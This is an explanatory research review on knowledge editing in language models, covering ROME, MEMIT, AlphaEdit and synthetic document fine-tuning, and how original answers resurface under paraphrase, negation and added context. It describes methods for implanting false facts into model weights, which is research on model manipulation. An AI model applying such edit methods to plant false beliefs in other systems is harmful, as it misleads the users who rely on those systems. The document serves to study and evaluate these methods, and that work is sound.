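# Resurfacing of original answers after a language model's facts have been overwritten

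## How a model's answer is overwritten, and what it means for the old one to return

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next word. This learning, called pretraining, gives the model answers to many factual questions. Some of those answers go out of date, and others were wrong from the start. Repeating pretraining to correct one answer would cost far too much, so researchers have developed ways to overwrite a chosen answer in a finished model. They also use these methods to install answers they know to be false. Pretraining is unlikely to have produced such an answer, so its appearance shows that the method had an effect.

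Resurfacing is the return of a model's original answer, the one it gave from pretraining, after an apparently successful change to a new answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which had learned in pretraining that Joe Biden was the president of the United States, so that it would answer Donald Trump. Given the words "The President of the United States is", the edited model named Trump, the new answer. When the same words followed the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", it named Biden, the original answer.

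### Facts and where a model keeps them

Researchers who study these edits usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, or (s, r, o). In the example, the subject is the United States, the relation is "has as president" and the object is Joe Biden. An edit replaces only the object, so (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o\*). To read a triple out of a model, researchers write the subject and relation as the start of a sentence and look at how the model continues it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle".

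Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next in each passage becomes slightly more probable. It doesn't write down such triples. If enough passages pair the presidency with Biden, his name becomes more probable after the matching words. The resulting knowledge depends on the wording and on the order in which the fact is stated. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" express one fact, yet Meng and colleagues needed two separate edits to change both. A model may also lack the true answer. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, gave a false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of their test cases. Because an original answer can return only if the model had one, Xie and colleagues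 tested only facts that the models had already learned.

Current language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's state separately. Both parts add their results to the state they receive:

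h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention and m(l) that of the feed-forward block. The final state is therefore the starting state plus everything that all the layers added along the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

At the last token, the model converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so a token that leads another by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token that leads by 3 is about 20 times as probable.

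The feed-forward block matters most for editing. Its first half converts the hidden state into a pattern of activity, the key, and its second half is a matrix that converts the key into a vector, the value, which is added to the residual stream. Many researchers treat that matrix as a memory, in which a key that encodes "United States" and "president" retrieves a value that encodes "Biden". Meng and colleagues tested where this happens by adding noise to the subject's tokens in 1,000 factual prompts, which cut the probability that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to what it had been without the noise. Restoring the state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points of recovery at that position, and attention for up to 1.6. They concluded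 that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

That evidence shows that some middle layers matter a great deal, but not that one layer holds the only copy of a fact. Layers add to a shared sum, so when one layer starts to push towards "Trump", the push towards "Biden" from other layers remains.

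### Three ways to overwrite an answer

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. To update the president's name, a developer would train the model on "The President of the United States is Donald Trump" and rephrasings of it. Training lowers −log P(o\*), which falls as the new answer, o\*, becomes more probable. Softmax bases each answer's probability on its score relative to the others, so raising Trump's score achieves this even if whatever the weights encode about Biden doesn't change. Fine-tuning can alter any weight, but developers often limit it to one layer or restrict how far each weight can move.

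Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact through a small, targeted change to the weights. The best-known methods first locate the feed-forward blocks that matter for a fact and then compute the change directly. Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits one matrix in one middle layer so that the key for "United States" retrieves a value that leads to "Trump". In the same year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They designed it to insert thousands of facts at once by spreading each change across several neighbouring layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they edited layers 3 to 8. Large numbers of edits tend to damage other knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by confining each change to directions that a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts barely uses. *Reproducibility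 Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found the method stable up to 3,000 successive edits, with performance degrading after about 5,000. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all leave the weights outside the edited matrices as they were after pretraining.

Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, imitates pretraining on a small scale. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model uses it to write many kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then criticises and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the web pages the trained model tends to bring up the claim in reply to unrelated questions. They then train the model on the mixture as if it were more pretraining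 text. The model in their experiments was usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the claims ranged from a golfer's career decision to an inverse cube law of gravity. For the presidency, the documents would cover an inauguration, cabinet appointments and foreign visits, all with Trump in office. The training text would then include the consequences of the new answer, which a single edited sentence does not supply. Slocum and colleagues based their procedure on earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025). They measure its success by belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when a model has to apply it, defend it or represent it internally.

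### Two datasets and three scores

Researchers mostly test knowledge editing on two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a true fact, a false replacement that the model initially scores low, rephrasings of the prompt, and prompts about similar subjects. The older ZsRE comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which attached natural-language questions to each relation in order to extract relations from text. Editing researchers adopted those questions because each one comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated question whose answer an edit should not change. Unlike in CounterFact, the new answer in ZsRE is usually correct.

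Researchers report three main scores on these datasets.

- Efficacy is success on the edited prompt. On CounterFact it is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the original one.
- Generalization is the same measure on paraphrases, such as "Who is the US president?"
- Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects on which the correct answer still wins. After the presidential edit, a question about the president of France should not produce Trump.

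ZsRE scores are stricter in one respect, since the answer must be the model's top choice. They also need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. AlphaEdit's locality of 32.55% on ZsRE with LLaMA3-8B is close to the unedited model's 31.89%, which is low because the model did not know most of the answers.

On CounterFact the scores separate methods that look identical on efficacy alone. Meng and colleagues obtained these percentages with single edits to GPT-2 XL:

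| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning carried the new answer over to many subjects that nobody had edited. The limit on weight change fixed much of that, but the new answers often failed under a paraphrase. ROME did well on all three measures. More recent methods also do well over long runs of edits. Fang and colleagues report 98.90% efficacy and 94.22% generalization for AlphaEdit after 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B, and Suresh and Hariharan obtained 99.25% and 93.40% when they repeated the experiment. Locality fell from 89.48% to about 68% in both cases. On CounterFact, though, efficacy and generalization are measured by comparing only two candidate answers,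 on prompts close to the edited one. An edit can therefore pass both tests even if the model outputs some other word and the original answer is only slightly less probable than the new one.

### Four possible outcomes of a test

When a researcher asks the edited model the presidential question in an unfamiliar form, there are four possible results. The model may name Trump, in which case the edit has held for that prompt. It may name Biden, and only this is resurfacing. It may name somebody else, such as Barack Obama. Or it may produce broken text because the edit has damaged the model as a whole.

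Suppose an edit changes a model's answer to who is US president from Biden to Trump. A test that records only whether the model answers Trump counts Obama, Biden and gibberish as the same failure, although an answer of Obama is no evidence that the original answer survived. Comparing the probabilities of Biden and Trump doesn't solve this, because Biden can be more probable than Trump while Obama is more probable than both. Xie and colleagues therefore measured both how often the edited model output the original answer and how often the original was more probable than the new one. When they put the original answer, repeated, before the prompt, models edited with a method named PMET output the original answer in 66.67% of cases and gave it a higher probability than the new one in 71.97%. In about one case in twenty, the original was therefore more probable than the new answer but was not the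 output. These percentages compare editing methods on difficult cases. They don't show how often the original answer returns after ordinary edits, because Xie and colleagues had filtered their test set for facts on which it came back.

A model can score very well on tests of its edits even when the editing has damaged it. After making 10,000 edits to GPT-J by fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues measured 99.4% efficacy in a model that could no longer write usable text. Its score for varied wording had dropped from 622.4 to 293.9, a sign of heavy repetition. If a damaged model fails to give the new answer, the failure may also be unrelated to the old one.

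### Suppression and replacement

After a successful edit, the original answer may be either suppressed or replaced in the weights. If it is suppressed, the model still encodes it, but something keeps it from reaching the output. If it is replaced, it is no more recoverable than it would be from a comparable model that never learned it, and the model uses the new answer as ordinary knowledge. Replacement requires both conditions because a model could lose the original answer, such as Biden, without properly learning the new one, such as Trump.

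Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original answer. Earlier research had found that transformers can retrieve a fact by several routes, and that later layers partly compensate when a researcher disables one layer, so it is puzzling that changing one layer is enough to overwrite a fact. They propose that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and that later layers attend to this signal too heavily, so it drowns out the routes that still lead to the original answer.

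A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce the presidential case. Let c, between 0 and 1, measure how closely a prompt matches the edited prompt at the edited layer. That layer adds 5c to the logit for Trump, while the other, unedited layers still add 2 to the logit for Biden. The edited layer's contribution is proportional to c because the effect of a ROME edit on the layer's output grows in proportion to the match between the prompt's key and the edited key. The model answers Trump when c is above 0.4 and Biden when c is below it. In a second model whose other layers have also changed, so that they add 2 to Trump and nothing to Biden, the answer is Trump for every value of c.

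| Match c | First model: Trump, Biden | Output | Second model: Trump, Biden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0, 2 | Trump | 7.0, 0 | Trump |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2 | Trump | 4.5, 0 | Trump |
| 0.3 | 1.5, 2 | Biden | 3.5, 0 | Trump |
| 0 | 0, 2 | Biden | 2.0, 0 | Trump |

On the edited prompt, both models answer Trump, with a probability above 95% when Trump and Biden are the only possible answers. An efficacy test therefore cannot distinguish them, and neither can a paraphrase test if its paraphrases keep c above 0.4. At c = 0.3, the first model gives Biden a probability of about 62%, while the second still gives Trump about 97%.

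A small variation produces the third answer. Suppose the other layers have stopped favouring Biden but have not started to favour Trump, and they add 1 to Obama. The model then answers Trump only when c is above 0.2, and Obama when c is below that. This model meets neither definition, because the original answer is gone and the new one has not become ordinary knowledge.

In a real model, the layers' contributions depend on one another and on the prompt, so the 2 for Biden would not stay fixed. Xie and colleagues found that when they put a prefix before the edited prompt, certain attention modules in later layers added information about the original answer, while the build-up of the new answer in earlier layers weakened. In the toy example, this corresponds to lowering c and raising the 2 at the same time.

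In the presidential case, the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" contains the original answer. If an edited model then says Biden, it may be drawing on what remains in its weights from pretraining, or it may be repeating the name from the question, and the output looks the same either way. Telling these apart requires a never-known control, such as a comparable model that never learned the fact but receives the same prefix.

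## Audits of the standard editing scores

AlphaEdit's efficacy score of almost 99% on CounterFact comes from comparing two candidate answers, whereas a person using an edited model asks a question and reads whatever the model writes. Several groups have audited the standard scores by letting edited models answer freely or by testing the same fact in another form. Most scores fell, some to nearly zero. The survival of the original answer is only one of many possible causes of a low score in these audits.

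### How a score can be too high

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call this free generation, or autoregressive decoding. Many editing studies replace it with teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct preceding tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which adopts free generation as a core measure, gives a definition of each. For a prompt x and a new answer y\*, the model's token at position j is

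- free generation: ŷ(j) = argmax P(v | x, ŷ(1), …, ŷ(j−1))
- teacher forcing: ŷ(j) = argmax P(v | x, y\*(1), …, y\*(j−1))

where argmax picks the token v with the highest probability. In free generation, one wrong token can divert everything after it. With teacher forcing it cannot, because the tester replaces the wrong token before the model goes on. The score is usually the share of positions at which the model's token matches the new answer.

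*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If each word counts as one token, a model whose original answer is fully intact gets the first token wrong by producing "Illinois". The tester then feeds it "Massachusetts", and the model easily produces "Institute of Technology", because those words often follow "Massachusetts" in ordinary text. It scores three out of four, or 75%, without having learned the new workplace.

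Liu and colleagues measured this effect on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 2,000 of the ZsRE questions that test locality. A second model judged that Llama's own answers agreed with the dataset's on about 33% of them. With teacher forcing, Llama matched 40.6% of the answer tokens on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it did not. A gap of only three points makes this score a poor measure of whether a model knows a fact. Strict scoring can instead underestimate what a model knows. When they required every token of the dataset's answer to match, Llama scored 0.5% even on the questions where it agreed, since "MIT" doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

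Editing methods also often train with teacher forcing. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that when the new facts come in a passage, the earlier text can make a fact the model has not learned look like a plausible continuation, so the training error understates how much the model still has to learn. In one case from *CRANE* (2026), the teacher-forced score is nearly perfect even though the model's written reasoning rejects the new answer.

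Teacher forcing also ends the test at the last token of the new answer. Some studies let the model generate freely but keep this cutoff. *HoReN* (2026), for instance, fixes the output to the length of the new answer and scores the share of matching tokens. A model that wrote "Illinois Institute of Technology" would again score 75% in the simplified example, although it had given the original answer word for word. The cutoff also removes anything the model would have written next. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) notes that an edited model may give the new answer and then revert to the original one. It therefore counts an edit as successful if the output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer but not the original. This rule would wrongly fail a model that wrote "Donald Trump, who succeeded Joe Biden".

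Newer work such as *HiEdit* (2026) still scores edits by comparing the new answer's probability with the original's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, scored each edit both by this comparison and by exact match. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the original in 86.7% of cases in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's output matched the new answer in only 42.0%. In most of the cases that passed only the comparison, the model probably gave a third answer or another wording, since the original was less probable than the new answer. The comparison therefore counts many failed edits as successes, but few of these are likely to be returns of the original answer.

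Finally, a user's question may differ from the edited prompt much more than the standard paraphrases do, if only because other text comes before it.

### The Mirage study

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the combined effect of these scoring choices. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering collections. They edited each of three open models only on questions it had answered wrongly, so the new answer was the correct one. They tested fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, MEND (which trains a second network to predict weight changes), and GRACE and WISE (which store edits in components added to the model). Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model.

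Each edit was scored in two ways. The standard scoring used the bare question, teacher forcing, an answer cut at the target length, and the share of matching tokens. The realistic scoring put the instruction "Please answer the question" before the question and let the model generate until a natural stopping point, and GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the answer was correct. Average efficacy fell from 95.6% under the standard scoring to 38.9% under the realistic scoring on QAEdit. It also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's new questions explain little of the drop.

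To see which choice mattered most, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Put in order, their results show efficacy, in per cent, as the test becomes more realistic from left to right:

| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation, cut at target length | Same, judged by a model | Same, without the cut | Same, with an instruction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
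| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

Scores fell by far the most when the models were allowed to write past the length of the new answer. Teacher forcing made little difference to most methods when the test question was identical to the edited one. It mattered more when the instruction came before the question. With the output still cut to the length of the new answer, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% and GRACE's from 41.2% to 3.6%.

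In many of the failures, the edited model began with the new answer and then failed to stop. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, whose new answer for the end of April Fools' Day was April 1st, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The instruction raised the scores of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT because it helped the models stop in time. These failures make an edit less useful, but they are not cases of the original answer resurfacing.

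GRACE is a more likely source of resurfacing because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and looks up each edit in an added store. If an instruction before the question makes that lookup fail, the model should give its original answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark answers only as correct or incorrect, so their scores do not measure how often the original wrong answer came back with any of the methods.

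They also made 1,000 successive edits to one model. Under realistic scoring, fine-tuning kept an average efficacy of 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Locality fell to 21.3% on average, so the edits had damaged much knowledge they were not meant to change.

### Negated queries and true-or-false questions

The Mirage study changed how a test obtains and scores the answer, but the new answer was still the correct one. Liu and colleagues (2025) used questions to which the new answer is wrong. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had absorbed this fact should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not". Liu and colleagues also edited models with the statement that her mother tongue is not English, then tested them with the affirmative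 sentence. In another test, the model had to say whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false.

They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, with each of nine methods on four datasets. Two of these need a word of introduction: MCF is a version of CounterFact, and MQuAKE is a set of edits meant for multi-hop questions. AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, are typical of the nine:

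| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New answer after "is", edited with "is not" | New answer judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing ties the subject directly to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them. This is plausible because these methods compute the weight change from the hidden state at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". The model reads from left to right, so that state is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited layer therefore pushes equally towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can take account of "not".

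The results are less uniform than Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit's new answer almost never followed "is not", and none of the other eight methods exceeded 8.2% on Llama. Liu and colleagues also give no scores for unedited models on the negated queries, so a general weakness with negation could account for part of the effect. If an edited model still encodes that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, "is not English" is a true completion, so the same output can come from a crude edit or from an intact original answer. They also counted only the new answer, and not how often the model wrote "French", which would have been the right kind of answer to the negated query after a successful edit.

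The true-or-false test has a better baseline. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, and those that the unedited model called neither true nor false. But they kept statements that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards, which lowers the score. The results also varied widely by model, with Llama accepting 76.5% of AlphaEdit's new answers on MCF and Qwen 31.2%. A reply of "false" shows that the model did not apply the new answer in that format. It is not direct evidence for the original answer, because it doesn't show which answer the model would give instead.

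### The surface-compliance study

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the edited model choose between the original and new answers. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer in free generation but does not pick it in this test.

They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 questions from ZsRE. To find facts on which the unedited model's answers were stable, they had it write a passage supporting its own answer, and kept the fact only if it gave the same answer after reading the passage. For example, the unedited model answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit was meant to replace this with the correct answer, John Russell Hind. They tested the editing methods AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which uses reinforcement learning to produce weight changes), and UltraEdit (which computes weight changes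 without training).

The multiple-choice prompt listed the question, the original answer as option A and the new answer as option B. In one version the model had to choose between these two. In the other it could also choose C, "I am uncertain / not sure". The table sets the share of choices that went to the new answer beside three measures of efficacy, all in per cent:

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Free generation, judged by a model | Chose the new answer |
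|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 | 37.3 |

The three methods score about the same with teacher forcing but differ in free generation, and in the multiple-choice test only AlphaEdit stays far above the unedited model. AlphaEdit scores 79.4% in that test and 78.00% in free generation, so the study gives little sign of surface compliance for this method as a whole, and Gu and colleagues say that it effectively modifies the model's memory. Their case for surface compliance rests on RLEdit and UltraEdit. When the uncertain option was available, models edited with these two methods chose it much more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues also say that these models chose the new answer less often than the unedited model, but the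 figures in the table are slightly higher for the edited models. Either way, these edits barely changed how often the model chose the new answer.

Gu and colleagues computed a likelihood margin, log P(new answer) − log P(original answer), on the edited prompt. The margin averaged 8.17 for RLEdit. If the logarithms are natural, this makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the original. Yet the model chose the new answer only 41.9% of the time when shown both.

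They infer that such edits make a model imitate the new answer without overwriting the original. The unedited model's choices weaken this inference. When Gu and colleagues checked whether the order of the options affected the choice, the unedited model picked the new answer between 38.4% and 51.3% of the time. If the test revealed which answer a model holds, an unedited model should almost always pick the original, especially on facts selected because the model held them firmly. One likely reason it did not is that the new answers are true, and a model may recognise a correct name that it would not have produced. The test also prints the original answer in the prompt, so a model can choose it because it looks plausible. A useful control would replace the original answer with another wrong name. If the edited model chose that name just as often, its choices would not show what it had kept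 from pretraining.

An edited model may also choose badly because editing has damaged it and it can no longer handle the question. When Gu and colleagues continued editing up to 20,000 facts, AlphaEdit's performance on general benchmarks fell steadily, which fits Suresh and Hariharan's finding that the method degrades after about 5,000 edits. This damage is less of a concern for AlphaEdit at 1,000 edits. However, Gu and colleagues attribute the rise in uncertain choices under RLEdit and UltraEdit to damaged stability, and these choices are not returns to the original answer.

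Added passages changed the choices of every model. After a passage that supported the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. Because the passage states the original answer, the edited model may simply have followed the text. An irrelevant passage cut the unedited model's choices of the new answer from 33.7% to 17.6%, so the test is sensitive even to unrelated text. With an irrelevant passage, the AlphaEdit model still chose the new answer 69.4% of the time.

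Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts twice more, installing false answers in the second round and restoring the first-round answers in the third. Across the three rounds, the share of choices that went to the most recently installed answer was 79.4%, 56.6% and 56.8% for AlphaEdit, and 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8% for RLEdit. In the second round, many choices returned to the answer the model had given before any editing. This is evidence of resurfacing, though it is also harder to make a model prefer a false answer than a true one.

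Their clearest sign that an original answer survived came from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and did not depend on multiple choice. UltraEdit's standard efficacy score, the share of tokens predicted correctly with teacher forcing, was 74.20%, but its efficacy in free generation was only 23.29%. The likelihood margin averaged −7.28, so the original answer was still far more probable than the new one on the edited prompt itself. The unedited model already scored 41.92% with teacher forcing, so editing accounted for only part of the 74.20%.

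### Which audits count the original answer

Neither the Mirage study nor the negation and true-or-false tests count original answers separately from other errors. The rule in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* checks for the original answer, but its success rate doesn't distinguish outputs that contain the original from outputs that lack the new answer. Gu and colleagues record choices of the original answer, but their test offers only two names, so a model that would otherwise give a different wrong answer must pick one of them or answer that it is uncertain.

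Holmov and colleagues counted how often an edited model gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one. For ROME the share was between 0.0% and 1.7% on three models. For MEMIT it was 7.2% on GPT-2 XL and no more than 0.2% on the other two. These low shares are compatible with their view that the original answer stays in the weights, because the edits work well on these prompts. The result also depends on which answer counts as original. On GPT-2 XL, the most probable word after a MEMIT edit was the same as before the edit in 14.4% of cases, twice the 7.2% found with the dataset's original answer. So in some cases the model kept an earlier answer of its own that differed from the dataset's.

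*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities of three answers after an edit. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model is asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The correct answer is Jobs's college, the original answer is Bill Gates's college, and "Steve Jobs" is the edit's new answer, misplaced because the question asks for a college. On such questions, ROME raised the average probability of the misplaced answer in GPT-J from 0.27% to 41.03% and lowered that of the original answer from 12.61% to 3.65%. After the edit, the misplaced answer was at least as probable as the correct one on about 65% of the questions. The original answer was at least as probable as the correct one on about 19%, down from 69% in the unedited model.

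## Rephrased questions and added context

Answering which college Microsoft's founder attended requires a second fact besides the edited one. A simpler test asks only for the edited fact, but rewords the prompt or puts other text before it. Rewording alone rarely brings back the original answer. Adding text that contains the original answer, or something closely tied to it, brings it back much more often. But a model can also take the answer from that text, whether or not its weights still encode it.

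### Paraphrases and conversations

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, counted new and original answers separately. They made one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B-chat, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. They then let the model write freely and searched the first sentence of its output for both answers.

Two of their methods are useful as reference points. KN, which changes a few individual neurons, barely worked: the new answer appeared on only 2.3% of the edited prompts, so a model edited with KN behaves roughly like an unedited one. IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt along with 16 worked examples, so the original answer is certainly still there. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs with the new answer, then the percentage with the original:

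| Prompt | KN | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.6 / 32.8 | 74.7 / 2.2 | 78.2 / 2.0 | 98.0 / 1.3 |
| Passage about the subject, then the edited prompt | 1.7 / 50.8 | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 |
| Same passage, with a pronoun for the subject in the prompt | 1.0 / 43.3 | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 83.5 / 8.7 |
| User doubts the new answer | 0.8 / 49.1 | 16.9 / 40.7 | 24.2 / 33.9 | 1.3 / 49.3 |

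Standard generalization scores are often above 90%, but they only compare the probabilities of two answers. When models edited with ROME generated text freely, the new answer was missing from their responses to about a quarter of the paraphrases. The original answer appeared in only 2.2%, so most of these failures were third answers or other wordings. A model can also fail to recall a new fact under a rewording when no older answer competes with it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models that had learned facts from plain statements recalled 99.7% of them in that form and none when the request took the form of a list. One internal state depended on the form of the request, and replacing it with its counterpart from the plain statement raised the list score to 96.3%.

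ROME and MEMIT hold up fairly well under paraphrase, partly because they act at the subject's last token. As with the negated queries, words after that token don't change its hidden state, so "Tim Cook, who is employed by" triggers the edited layer as strongly as "Tim Cook, who works for". But a sentence placed before the name can change that hidden state.

With IKE, which changes no weights, the original answer came back on even fewer paraphrases than with ROME. Rarely seeing the original answer on paraphrases is therefore not evidence that the model has lost it.

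The passage in the second row was about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, from which Ma and colleagues had deleted the original answer. After this passage, the original answer came back in 26.3% of cases with ROME and 50.8% with KN. On paraphrases, KN's rate had been 32.8% and ROME's about a fifteenth of that. The rise in KN's rate suggests that the passages helped the model recover the answer. It could not have copied the deleted word, but it may have inferred the answer from the remaining text. For example, a passage about Danielle Darrieux that no longer contains "French" may still mention Bordeaux and Paris. Replacing the subject's name with a pronoun weakened the edits further, since the question then lacked the token on which ROME and MEMIT act.

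Ma and colleagues concluded that editing suppresses the original answer without erasing it. Their other results are more mixed:

- When an invented conversation about the subject came before a ZsRE question, ROME's new answer appeared in 15.1% of outputs and the original in 0.8%. The edit mostly failed, but the original answer hardly ever took its place.
- For real changes between 2021 and 2023, edited into GPT-J with ROME, the outdated answer came back in 6.3% of cases after a related passage, compared with 9.4% on paraphrases.
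- Fine-tuning a single layer of Llama-2 produced the new answer in 90.6% of cases after a related passage and the original in 11.4%. Some outputs contained both.

They also found that ROME and MEMIT edits failed more often under paraphrase when the fact was well known. Standard datasets contain many obscure facts, so their scores probably overstate how well edits to familiar facts hold up. The comparison measured only how often models gave the new answer, so it doesn't show whether better-known original answers return more often.

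In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user in conversations of up to five turns with Llama-2-7B-chat, whose MEMIT edits had passed the usual test. Human annotators read the 50 conversations and found that the model returned to its original answer in 38% and rejected the new answer without settling on either in another 22%. After one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, the model correctly said that Dawkins is a biologist, then contradicted itself about who wrote the book. GPT-4 had instructions not to suggest either answer at the start, but to end by asking which of the two was right, so many of the conversations probably contained the original answer before the model returned to it.

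The prompts that express doubt have a similar weakness. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses two of them to test how stable an edit is. In one, the user objects that the answer must be something else. In the other, the user states the original answer, and the prompt also includes a prewritten reply in which the model apologizes and agrees. This second prompt mainly tests whether a model will keep giving its answer after a reply written for it has already conceded the point.

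### The CHED benchmark and CoRE

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues test how preceding text affects an edited model's answers. Their benchmark, CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), adds a sentence of at most 20 words before the edited prompt for 21,782 CounterFact facts. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence contains the original answer, mentioning that he started playing basketball in high school. Another is about FIBA, the international basketball federation, and doesn't contain the word "basketball". Park and colleagues found related terms such as FIBA in Wikidata, an open database of linked facts, and had GPT-4o mini write the sentences.

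CHED deliberately uses rare terms. In a trial with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sentences with rare terms related to the original answer cut the success rate from 90.9% to 72.7%, while sentences with common terms cut it only to 88.0%. CHED is therefore a hard test, and everyday conversation would probably disturb an edit less.

After 1,000 edits per method to the same model, Park and colleagues measured the following success rates, in per cent. An output succeeded if it contained the new answer and not the original:

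| Model | No added sentence | Contains original answer | Related to original | Contains new answer | Related to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
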